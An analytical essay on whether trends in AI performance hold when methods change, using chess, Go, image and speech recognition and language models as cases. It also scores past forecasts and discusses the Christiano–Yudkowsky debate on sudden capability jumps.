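For a trend to hold through a change of methods, the gains from the old and new methods must also add together. This is realistic for reasoning models, which start as pretrained models, and for Stockfish, which kept its old search when it adopted a neural network. AlexNet, however, discarded hand-designed features, so its predecessors' progress contributed nothing to its score. When one method replaces another like this, the best result comes from whichever method is ahead, and the trend can bend sharply when the new method overtakes the old one.

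Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply the idea to METR's time horizons. They multiply an S-curve for base models by another for reasoning, and argue that the second hid the flattening of the first. They also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one flattens. Its growth rate falls as each curve levels off. With three such curves, the rate drops from three units to two, then to one, and ends near zero. New curves would have to keep joining to hold the rate steady.

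Ge and colleagues put the midpoint of the base-model curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. An S-curve is at half its final height at its midpoint, so after that date reasoning could raise the time horizon by less than a factor of two. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, one doubling every 3.6 months, models would have passed that limit by late September. The reasoning curve may therefore have a later midpoint than they estimated, or a third curve may have begun. They offered the model as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a rigorous forecast. Its flexibility is a weakness, because an analyst can explain any continued growth by adding another curve.

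### Joining the record at parity

A frontier series also leaves out the period when a new method is worse than the old one. Suppose the old method scores 100 and gains two points a year, while a new one scores 80 and gains six. The new method catches up after five years, when both score 110. It therefore enters the series close to the existing trend, however different the technique is.

This effect limits the jump but makes a bend more likely, because a method that starts behind can only catch up by improving faster. In the example, the record's slope triples once the new method catches up. A record that neither jumps nor bends needs a further explanation, such as a new method that slows down soon after it takes the lead.

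In image recognition after AlexNet, two new methods overtook the old ones by only small margins. The vision transformer narrowly beat the best convolutional networks when it appeared. Models trained on captions were well behind the record at first, and a model trained on both captions and labels later passed it by less than a point. Neither change made accuracy improve faster, probably in part because accuracy was already near its ceiling.

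AlexNet is a counterexample. In Entropic Thoughts' plot of the 2012 contest entries, only one or two used deep learning, and they performed far better than the rest. Nearly every team had switched to deep learning by the following year.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggests why such cases are unusual. When a developer releases a better audio player, people already have a slightly worse one, so even rapid copying of the new program changes little. The argument fails when slightly worse versions exist but the measure excludes them. Aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic non-stop in 1919. It averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners, and the jump in the record was that large because earlier aeroplanes lacked the range to make the crossing at a slower speed.

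### Was progress gradual inside the research?

If a jump appears only because the record leaves out earlier versions, those versions should exist somewhere, and for AlexNet they do. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) reported convolutional networks that ran on graphics processors and had the best published results on three benchmarks, with error rates of 0.35% on handwritten digits, 2.53% on photographs of toys and 19.51% on small colour pictures in ten categories. A year later, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported near-human accuracy on the digits and records on many other common tests.

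The technique had therefore led on small images for well over a year before it won on ImageNet. These tests show that the method was improving in public. But none of them used ImageNet, so they can't show whether ImageNet error would have fallen gradually if someone had entered a similar network in 2010 or 2011.

The evidence from Go is better, because researchers published results for networks of several sizes. In December 2014, ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Maddison, Huang and colleagues trained networks to predict expert moves in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each network then played GNU Go, a traditional program, choosing its moves without search. The last column converts each network's results to a rating difference.

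| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won | Lead over GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters per layer | 37.5% | 3.4% | −581 points |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% | 84 points |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% | 293 points |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% | 501 points |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% | 616 points |

The smallest network predicted moves about as well as existing programs. Crazy Stone's predictor was right 35% of the time, and a small neural network from 2008 was right 34.6% of the time. The researchers then gained about 1,200 rating points, mainly by making the network larger. More than half of that gain came from adding filters to the smallest network, and each later step added about 200 points or less. A developer who went straight from the smallest network to the largest would have seen most of that gain in one jump.

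Maddison and colleagues also combined their largest network with Monte Carlo search, and the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games, a gain of about 325 Elo points. The network alone had won 11% of its games against the 2-dan program Pachi, a deficit of about 365 points. The combined program was therefore roughly as strong as Pachi, though strength against one opponent does not carry over exactly to another.

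In late 2014, DeepMind's published work was still around four ranks below the best Go programs, which were close to 6 dan. By October 2015, AlphaGo was more than four ranks above them on a single machine. The program had improved by perhaps eight ranks in ten months, and about half of that gain came before it reached the old record. A series of DeepMind's own versions would probably have shown a bend rather than the single large step that appeared in public results.

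### Many small improvements

Progress may also be smooth because it consists of many small gains, so no single idea moves the total much. Grace found that improvement in six areas of algorithms tended to be incremental over years. Averaging accounts for some of the smoothness. Programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle, improved by 5% to 15% a year overall, but the gains on individual problems varied widely.

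Modern Stockfish fits this explanation well, since its developers test thousands of minor changes, but earlier chess progress fits it less well. Grace counted two large jumps on the CCRL list after 2006, both from new versions of Rybka, while twelve other changes at the top of the list were barely visible.

For language models, the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* count strongly against the idea that smooth trends come from many small improvements. The researchers removed improvements such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order, one at a time and together. Most individual changes saved less than half the computation. Multiplying their separate effects gives a 21.7-fold saving, but together they saved only 7.9-fold because some of them overlapped. At the scale of 2023 models, the transformer and the switch to training smaller models on more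 text together account for 88% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale. Progress in this case looked smooth mostly because budgets grew.

### Neglected problems and wealthy newcomers

A trend set by small teams is easier to break. Small teams wrote the leading Go programs in 2013. Of the 14 that Grace listed, individuals or pairs had written nine and university groups the other five. DeepMind then brought a large professional team and far more hardware. In chess, by contrast, many volunteers had already been refining open-source engines for years, and adding neural evaluation brought only a small immediate gain.

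Money alone was not enough to break a trend, though. Deep Blue was the most expensive system in the history of computer chess, yet by Regan's estimates it played only about 50 points above a straight line from Belle in 1983 to Hydra in 2005. That put it about a year ahead of the trend, well within the margin of error. MoGo ran on supercomputers, but it caused no obvious jump in the Go record either. Both systems used methods that gained little from each doubling of computing power. AlphaGo combined large resources with a method that could use them, and removing either would have made the break much smaller.

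AI Impacts similarly argues that if more hardware reliably improves performance, developers will usually have bought it already. Extra hardware therefore causes a jump only when developers suddenly become able to use it. This happened in Go when convolutional networks made good use of graphics processors, which had been of little use to older programs.

Language models improved faster after 2024. One part of their training had previously received little investment, but general neglect is a poor explanation for the faster progress because several of the world's richest companies were already competing to improve the models.

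### A new input to scale

Companies had spent most of their training budgets on pretraining before they turned to large-scale reinforcement learning. An input that starts small can grow much faster than the total budget. Suppose a company spends 99 units on pretraining and one on reinforcement learning. Multiplying its reinforcement learning spending by 100 raises the total from 100 to 199, which is less than double. Multiplying that spending by another ten raises the total to 1,099, more than five times the previous budget.

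This predicts that progress will speed up for a while, then return towards its earlier pace once reinforcement learning takes a large share of spending. Longer thinking adds another input in the same way, although developers pay for it each time someone uses the model. Capability scores fit the first half of the prediction, but the return to a slower pace had not appeared by late 2026. This may mean that reinforcement learning still had room to grow, that companies had found more efficient ways to do it, or that better pretraining had begun to sustain the faster pace instead.

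A higher return on computing power steepens a trend for longer than a new input that starts small. If each tenfold increase in budget brings twice the usual gain, the trend stays twice as steep as long as budgets grow and the higher return lasts. The transformer had this kind of advantage over the LSTM, as did AlphaGo's networks over ordinary Monte Carlo search. The vision transformer also gained more from large budgets, but the extra gain did not visibly speed up progress in the ImageNet record.

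### What an observer could have checked

Some of these explanations rest on facts that were available before the break. Grace published the list of small Go teams two years before AlphaGo's first professional match. The neural move predictors were also public, and two groups had reached similar results independently. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014), from the University of Edinburgh, reported a system that predicted up to 44.4% of expert moves and consistently beat GNU Go. Maddison and colleagues stated that their aim was "to build a strong Go playing program". A careful observer in early 2015 could have known that Go had been neglected, that a new technique looked promising, and that a wealthy company had started working on it, but not how much DeepMind would spend.

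A similar warning sign appeared in image recognition in 2011, when convolutional networks already led on small images and graphics processors had made them fast to train. Researchers can also test early how much designs gain from more computing power, by training the old and new ones with several amounts of it and comparing how quickly each improves. The comparison of transformers with LSTMs used models of at most 29 million parameters, small enough for a university to train. Researchers must still extrapolate a long way from such tests to the amounts of computing power used commercially.

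These signs would also have produced false alarms. Neural evaluation had already worked in shogi, but when Stockfish adopted it, chess ratings rose by less than two years' worth of progress. Deep Blue had an exceptional budget but stayed near the trend. These signs can identify measures where a break is plausible, but they are little help in estimating its size.

The reasons a trend might hold are harder to check in advance. Growth in computing power is the exception, because analysts can measure budgets and ask whether they are likely to keep rising. Entry at parity can be tested only if researchers publish results that are still below the record, as they did in Go. Nobody knows how high an S-curve will go until it begins to flatten, or whether another will begin in time to replace it. A trend that has been steady so far could reflect a reliable supply of new methods, or just a few that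 happened to arrive at convenient intervals.

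## How well did forecasts made before a change predict what followed?

A forecast published before the outcome is a fairer test of a trend than a line fitted to results already known. Such forecasts exist for chess, Go and language models. In chess and Go, people who extended a trend came closer than most experts who relied on judgement. Forecasts about language models have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, whether people extended a trend or relied on judgement.

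### A bet and a trend in chess

Experts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic about computer chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (quoted in Open Philanthropy's 2016 history of early AI predictions), but it took 40 years.

David Levy, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), expected much slower progress. In 1968 he bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He had gone further in 1973, in a passage that the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap reproduces. He wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, that he doubted a program would become an International Master before 2000, and that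 an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". He reasoned that the field had made little conceptual progress in two decades.

Levy was right about the extra ten years, but only just. Regan records that the program Hitech passed 2400, the rating an International Master needs, in 1988, and that Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0 in 1989. By then Levy had not competed seriously for more than ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and still used a handwritten evaluation and a deep search, so Levy was wrong to assume that programs needed new ideas to reach that level.

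A trend line that uses results nobody had in 1968 gives a better answer. *ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998) charts the rise of the best programs from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. A straight line between those points reaches Levy's rating of 2380 in 1990, a few weeks after he lost to Deep Thought.

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Ray Kurzweil observed that chess programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best humans barely improved. He extended that trend and expected a computer to beat the world champion by about 1998, or by 2000 in some accounts. It happened in 1997, one to three years earlier. His choice of starting point made little difference to the forecast. Programs first earned ratings above 2200 in the early 1980s, Hitech passed 2400 in 1988, and Deep Thought reached 2552 soon afterwards. Adding 45 points a year to each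 of these ratings gives dates between 1994 and 1997 for reaching Kasparov's level of about 2800.

One accurate forecast from someone who made hundreds is weak evidence that the forecaster's method works. Kurzweil judged 89 of the 108 predictions in his 1999 book to be entirely correct, but IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* calls scoring them difficult and contentious. The chess forecast is easy to check because it had a clear outcome and a date.

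At a 1984 conference, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In 1990, two groups that had built leading chess machines forecast the effect of deeper search and reached opposite conclusions. Hans Berliner's group had their program play against itself at different depths, and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's group, which had built Deep Thought, projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that looked 14 or 15 half-moves ahead. By Regan's estimate, Deep Blue played at about 2850 in 1997, much better than Berliner's group expected and much worse than Hsu's group projected. Both groups had tried to predict the effect of a single improvement, whereas Kurzweil's forecast only required the overall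 rate of progress to continue, whatever its causes.

No change of method occurred between Kurzweil's forecast and Deep Blue's victory, so his success does not show that trends survive one.

### Yamashita's forecast for Go

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote Go-playing programs, extended the trend in the best programs' ranks and predicted that they would surpass the best humans in about four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, about a year later than Yamashita predicted. If the milestone is dated to 2017, when programs were clearly superhuman, his forecast was about two years too early.

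Many experts expected Go programs to take much longer to beat top players than they did. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that it might take another ten years. But nobody surveyed expert opinion systematically, and some specialists were more optimistic. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, predicted superhuman Go within five years. Game AI researchers at a meeting around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

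Yamashita's forecast would probably have been worse if he had made it later. Progress slowed after 2012 to about half a rank a year. In 2015 the best humans were about seven and a half ranks ahead of Crazy Stone, judging by DeepMind's ratings. The date that an extrapolation gave would have depended on which period the forecaster used:

| Earlier pace | Date of superhuman play |
|---|---|
| 1.5 ranks a year, as in 2006 to 2012 | 2020 |
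| 1 rank a year, the long-run average | 2022 or 2023 |
| 0.5 ranks a year, as in 2012 to 2015 | 2030 |

All these dates are too late, and the one based on the most recent trend is the furthest off. Yamashita's forecast came close because Monte Carlo programs improved more slowly than he had assumed and neural networks then improved much faster, so the two errors roughly cancelled out. His forecast is therefore weak evidence that the trend in Go could be relied on.

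### The benchmark forecasts of 2021

Language models provide better tests because researchers asked groups of people to record forecasts and then scored all of them, including the bad ones. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of what the best results on four benchmarks would be at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for each result and competed for $5,000 per benchmark. They could combine trends, expert opinion and their own judgement.

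| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges that forecasters had considered 90% likely. Progress was slower than they expected only on the altered pictures.

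The error on MATH was partly due to timing. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the same forecasters had predicted only 21% for 2023 and 52% for 2025. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the record was 69.6% by June 2023. The record had therefore passed the 2025 forecast more than a year before the first reasoning models appeared, so that change of method cannot explain the error.

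Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, shortly after Minerva. He listed possible improvements, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how much each would add. He slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, but both results were well within his range. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated progress on MMLU. Steinhardt notes that two results are a small sample. He also had the advantage of forecasting only a year ahead, just after a large jump had shown how fast scores could rise.

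A larger tournament in 2022 compared specialists in AI and other fields with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well across 38 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. On AI, however, Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the advances that later happened, compared with 24.6% from the specialists. Even good forecasters give low probabilities to some events that happen, but an average below 10% is hard to explain unless the superforecasters tended to expect too little progress.

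### Extending the seven-month doubling

When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, reasoning models had existed for only six months. Most of the data came from before reasoning models, so anyone who extended the trend was assuming that the change of method would make little difference.

Time horizons that double every seven months become about seven times as long over the 20 months to November 2026. If they double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues reported that month, they become about 47 times as long, a level the seven-month trend would not have reached until June 2028. The 47 is only a rough figure because METR changed its tasks during this period. METR had warned in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had few models to base a faster estimate on.

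In January 2026, Cotra combined the trend with judgement, and her forecast was still too low. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the old trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her central guess to 24 hours and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would exceed 60 hours by the end of December.

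### Two forecasts of a slowdown

Some forecasters accepted that reasoning models had sped up progress but expected the faster pace to be temporary. Josh You argued this in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* in May 2025. OpenAI had used ten times as much computing power for o3's reasoning training as for that of o1, four months earlier. At that rate, the computing power for reasoning training would grow a thousandfold in a year, while the total computing power for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold. Reasoning training would soon account for much of the total and could then grow no faster than the total.

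The date depended on how far reasoning training was from the limit. Josh You cited an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training took about 6 × 10^23 operations, while the largest complete training runs took more than 10^26. Growth of ten times every four months would close a gap of about 170-fold in nine months. He therefore thought that reasoning training could reach the limit within a year, and that progress "may slow down" afterwards. He acknowledged that a shortage of suitable problems could slow reasoning training sooner, and that better data and algorithms could keep progress fast after growth in computing power had slowed.

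Another forecaster made a similar prediction in February 2026, when time horizons were doubling about every three and a half months. He expected the pace to slow in 2026 and return fully to a seven-month doubling in 2027. Even then, two years of faster growth would have left horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend, a lead of about two years at the old rate. He thought progress might instead speed up further if AI systems began to help researchers substantially.

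Neither slowdown was visible by November 2026. The year covered by You's forecast had ended six months earlier, and METR's latest doubling time was almost the same as in February. His prediction about computing power may still have been right, but it can't be checked because companies don't publish how much they use for reasoning training.

The February forecast remains open until the end of 2027. A fitted doubling time also responds slowly to a change of pace. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then every seven months for three months, the average doubling time over the whole period would be 3.7 months, so an estimate of 3.6 does not rule out a slowdown that began in the autumn. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR, in its study of Anthropic, found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

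### Todd's score for 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that events they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

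| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

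Todd had been more optimistic than most people on both of the benchmarks he missed. His prediction of six hours for the time horizon was more accurate. The largest error was in a forecast about mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed, and their median date for AI to solve an open problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

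One of the two reasons Todd gives for his errors is that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between it and the old trend. A forecaster who did this for the ECI in February 2025 would have expected a gain of about 13 points by June 2026. The reasoning line rose by 18, so the forecast would have been only about four months behind. Choosing the midpoint was sensible when both trends were plausible, but it meant the forecast would be wrong whichever one continued.

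Todd also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. On the S-shaped curve that links ability to scores, an improvement that raises a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to about 19%, and a score of 50% to 67%. A two-point gain near the bottom is therefore a sign that much larger gains are close. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

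In spring 2026, Todd remained cautious about a further acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he considered why Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to be ahead of trend, and thought chance or an unusually large training run was a more likely explanation than faster research with AI assistance. METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests that he was too cautious, though the cause is still disputed.

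Some recent forecasts were accurate, while others expected too little or too much progress. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of computer security skills, was 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software bugs, they expected 88% and the best score was 81%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Todd says that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now.

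### Trends compared with judgement

The forecasts that named or implied a date can be compared directly:

| Forecast | Basis | Expected | Happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | Judgement | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Levy, 1973: program of International Master strength | Judgement | After 2000 | 1988 | At least 12 years too late |
| Kurzweil, 1990: computer beats the chess champion | Trend | 1998 | 1997 | 1 year too late |
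| Yamashita, 2011: superhuman Go | Trend | 2015 | 2016 | 1 year too early |
| Coulom, 2014: program beats a top Go player | Judgement | 2024 | 2016 | 8 years too late |
| Hypermind, 2021: about 50% on MATH | Mixed | 2025 | 2022 | 3 years too late |
| AI researchers, 2024: major open problem in mathematics | Judgement | 2054 | 2026 | 28 years too late |
| METR's trend, extended from 2025: horizons 47 times as long | Trend | 2028 | 2026 | 1.6 years too late |

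Extending a trend produced much smaller errors than judgement alone. Part of the difference comes from forecast length, since a prediction for the next few years has less room to be wrong. The extension of METR's trend missed by only 1.6 years, but it predicted that models would take more than three years to reach a level they reached in 20 months. People also remember Kurzweil's and Yamashita's forecasts because they came true, and less successful extrapolations from the same years may have been forgotten.

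Since 2021, forecasts have mostly underestimated AI capabilities. One exception is a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, where Open Philanthropy found no overall bias in either direction when it pooled the questions. The recent errors are also not independent of one another. Someone who expected the old pace to continue after 2024 would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons, so a long list of failed forecasts may reflect a single mistake about the speed of progress.

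## How much can these cases tell us about the next change of method?

The cases so far include nine changes of method. The table gives the size of each jump in years of earlier progress, and "saturation" shows whether the measure was close to its ceiling when the method changed.

| Change of method | Jump | Slope change | Saturation | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 | None obvious | Little lasting change | No | Poor, because early ratings are informed guesses |
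| Images: AlexNet, 2012 | 3 to 6 years | Probably much steeper | No | Poor, with only two earlier results |
| Go: AlphaGo, 2015 | 4 to 5 years | 3 to 4 times as steep for two years | No | Fair |
| Text prediction: transformer, 2017 | 1 to 4 years, more in large training runs | Unknown | No | Poor, because estimates rely on extrapolation |
| Chess: AlphaZero and Leela, from 2017 | None visible | None visible | Close | Poor, because the hardware differed |
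| Chess: NNUE, 2020 | 1 to 2 years | None clear | Close | Good for the jump, fair for the slope |
| Images: vision transformer, 2020 | None visible | None visible | Close | Fair |
| Images: training on captions, from 2021 | None visible | None visible | Close | Fair |
| Language models: reasoning training, 2024 | 0.7 years | 1.3 to 2.3 times as steep | No | Good for mathematics and programming, weak elsewhere |

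No jump reaches ten years on its central estimate, although AlexNet and the transformer exceed ten years on some baselines. Changes of slope are more common, and their effects lasted longer. Four of the five method changes that did not alter the slope came when the measure was close to its ceiling, where faster progress would have been hard to see.

### A simple estimate

Laplace's rule of succession turns a tally like this into a probability. If something has happened k times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is:

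(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every underlying rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the first trial. Its estimate is 50% when there have been no trials, and it never reaches 0% or 100%.

If we count a trend as surviving a change of method when no single jump reaches ten years, all nine trends survived. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next one will survive is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%.

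A stricter definition counts a trend as surviving only if its slope stays about the same. We have to exclude the transformer because its effect on the slope is unknown. Five of the other eight trends survived, so the chance that the next one will is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. The stricter definition therefore raises the estimated risk of a break from 9% to 40%. Forecasters who look several years ahead need this definition.

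Judgements about individual cases affect the estimate almost as much as the definition does. A single steep line fits the ImageNet results nearly as well as a bent one, so AlexNet could be counted as a survival, which would raise the estimate to 70%. Go programs gained about 1.5 ranks a year for six years after Monte Carlo tree search arrived, compared with one a year before. Counting that change as a bend would lower the estimate to 50%. Even if every judgement were right and the cases were independent, five survivals in eight trials would give a 90% interval of about 35% to 83% for the underlying rate.

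### Nine changes, far fewer independent trials

The nine changes are not independent and may represent only four or five separate ideas. AlexNet, AlphaGo, Leela and NNUE all brought neural networks into fields that had relied on other techniques. The vision transformer was a language-model design applied to photographs. Most of these systems also depended on the same graphics processors, and some of the same people built them. Ilya Sutskever, for example, co-wrote the AlexNet paper, the 2014 study of move prediction in Go and the 2016 AlphaGo paper.

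Grouping the cases by idea doesn't make the estimate reliable, because the same idea had different results in different fields. For example, neural networks changed the trend in Go but not in chess.

The changes also differ in kind. NNUE replaced one component of a mature program, AlphaGo came from a wealthy newcomer to a neglected problem, and reasoning training added a stage to models that companies already had. Laplace's rule treats these changes as interchangeable. A forecaster who knew which of them the next change would resemble could make a much better forecast than 60%, but that is rarely clear in advance.

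### How cases get onto the list

The list includes a change of method only if the new method beat the old one. Promising techniques that failed didn't change the trend, and few people remember them. Leaving them out matters little when asking what happens once a new method has taken over, but it matters a lot when deciding whether a promising new technique is a reason to abandon the trend, because most of the cases where it wasn't are missing.

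The same problem exists inside successful projects. Issawiki asks how many designs DeepMind tried before it found AlphaGo's, and how good the second-best one was. If several rejected designs were nearly as strong, someone would probably have produced a similar program before long, but if the rest were far weaker, the jump in performance owed more to luck. DeepMind has not published enough to show which was the case.

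People can also be more likely to call a technique a new method when its results are dramatic. Null moves and late move reductions transformed how chess programs search, but their gains came gradually and they are considered refinements. If one of them had produced a sudden jump of 300 points, historians of computer chess might well have called it a new method. This bias makes breaks in the trend look more common than they are.

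Saturation has the opposite effect, making trends appear to survive. Without the vision transformer and training on captions, the trend survived in three of the remaining six cases, and the estimated chance of survival is 50%. Without the two chess cases as well, it survived in one of four, and the estimate is 33%. Some measures have also ended, including the ImageNet contest in 2017 and the SSDF chess list in 2023, so they can't be used to test whether a trend survives the next change of method.

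These biases don't cancel in any way that an analyst could calculate, so an estimate of 60% could be wrong in either direction.

### The long stall in speech recognition

Discussions of trend breaks in AI rarely mention speech recognition, although it has a long performance record from before neural networks became the standard method. The usual test is Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. Researchers report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken.

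According to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), Cambridge University achieved an error rate of 19.3% in 2000. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) describes a plateau of around 15% from the mid-2000s. Deep neural networks then replaced the older statistical models of speech sounds, and several groups could easily reach 12% to 14% with much simpler systems. IBM reached 8.0% in 2015. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) lists 6.6% as the next step, and Microsoft reported 5.1% in August 2017.

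The sources give only rough dates for the plateau. If it lasted from 2005 to 2011, error fell by 5% a year before it, not at all during it, and by about 16% a year from 2011 to 2017.

The size of the jump depends on how an analyst treats the stall. The yearly gain during the plateau was zero, so against that baseline any improvement equals an infinite number of years of progress. There was no jump relative to the pace from 2000 to 2005. That trend would have brought the error rate to about 11% by 2011, and the first deep networks were still behind it. It would have reached 8.2% by 2017, when the actual error rate was 5.1%, more than nine years ahead of the trend. As in image recognition, the lasting change was in the rate of improvement.

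Adding speech recognition barely changes the estimates. The chance of avoiding a ten-year jump rises from 91% to 92%, and the chance of keeping the same slope falls from 60% to 55%. Speech recognition also isn't a fully separate case. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, attributes the decade's progress partly to deep learning and faster graphics processors, which also drove progress in image recognition.

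A stall in the older methods is more informative. In speech, Go and image recognition, progress with the older methods had slowed or stopped shortly before neural networks overtook them, and the rate of improvement then rose sharply. In chess, the older programs were still improving when networks arrived, and the rate hardly changed. This suggests that a forecaster should not simply extend a plateau, and should perhaps expect a larger change if a new method arrives. But the sample is only four fields, all of which adopted the same technique, and it includes no plateau that lasted because no new method arrived.

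### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about what such cases imply for more powerful AI. Christiano expects mostly continuous progress. In conversations in late 2021, he said that giant jumps are rare when many people are already working on a problem and making steady gains, and that problems usually attract many people if solving them is worth a lot of money. He said Go was different because hardly anyone had invested in it. He presented these as claims about what is typical, and in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) he still gave a 30% chance to a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable very quickly.

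Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from Go. His essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returns to an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that AI would advance through accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies, so no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge of the game and played better without it. It also had a simpler design than its predecessor and came from a single laboratory. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any AI system improving its own design.

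Yudkowsky admits that he did not predict this and that he lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. The case is evidence against a rule that progress is always smooth, but he can't count it as a successful forecast.

Christiano replied partly by estimating how far ahead of schedule AlphaGo was. In September 2021 he first estimated that the final version was five or six years ahead. After redoing the arithmetic during the same conversation, he settled on about ten and agreed that this was much bigger. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen Go ranks as the unit in hindsight because they made progress look smooth. Christiano answered that his chart dated from before AlphaGo.

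He also asked Yudkowsky what he thought the graph of chess ratings looked like. Yudkowsky said he had no strong opinion, but guessed that the slope had risen a little for Deep Blue, levelled off, and jumped again for DeepMind's programs. The ratings show neither rise. Deep Blue was within the margin of error of the trend, and AlphaZero's design produced no visible jump on the SSDF list. This slightly supports Christiano's view, because chess had attracted far more effort than Go.

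A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that progress inside DeepMind may have been incremental. That would support Christiano's account, but it wouldn't have helped a forecaster who could see only published results.

Hanson replied that a bounded game reveals little about general ability. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple and powerful tool, like sorting algorithms or linear regression. He thought that systems with broad abilities would still need complicated combinations of many tools, and that finding another tool was weak evidence either way. Language models have since weakened this argument, because one general design now handles a very wide range of tasks.

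Another version of the objection has held up better. Yudkowsky concedes that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play", so a program can practise without limit and always learn who won. Most work offers no such feedback. Since 2024, language models' progress has sped up most clearly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can also check the answers. Go may therefore be a reasonable guide to progress in those subjects but a poor one for work that needs human judgement.

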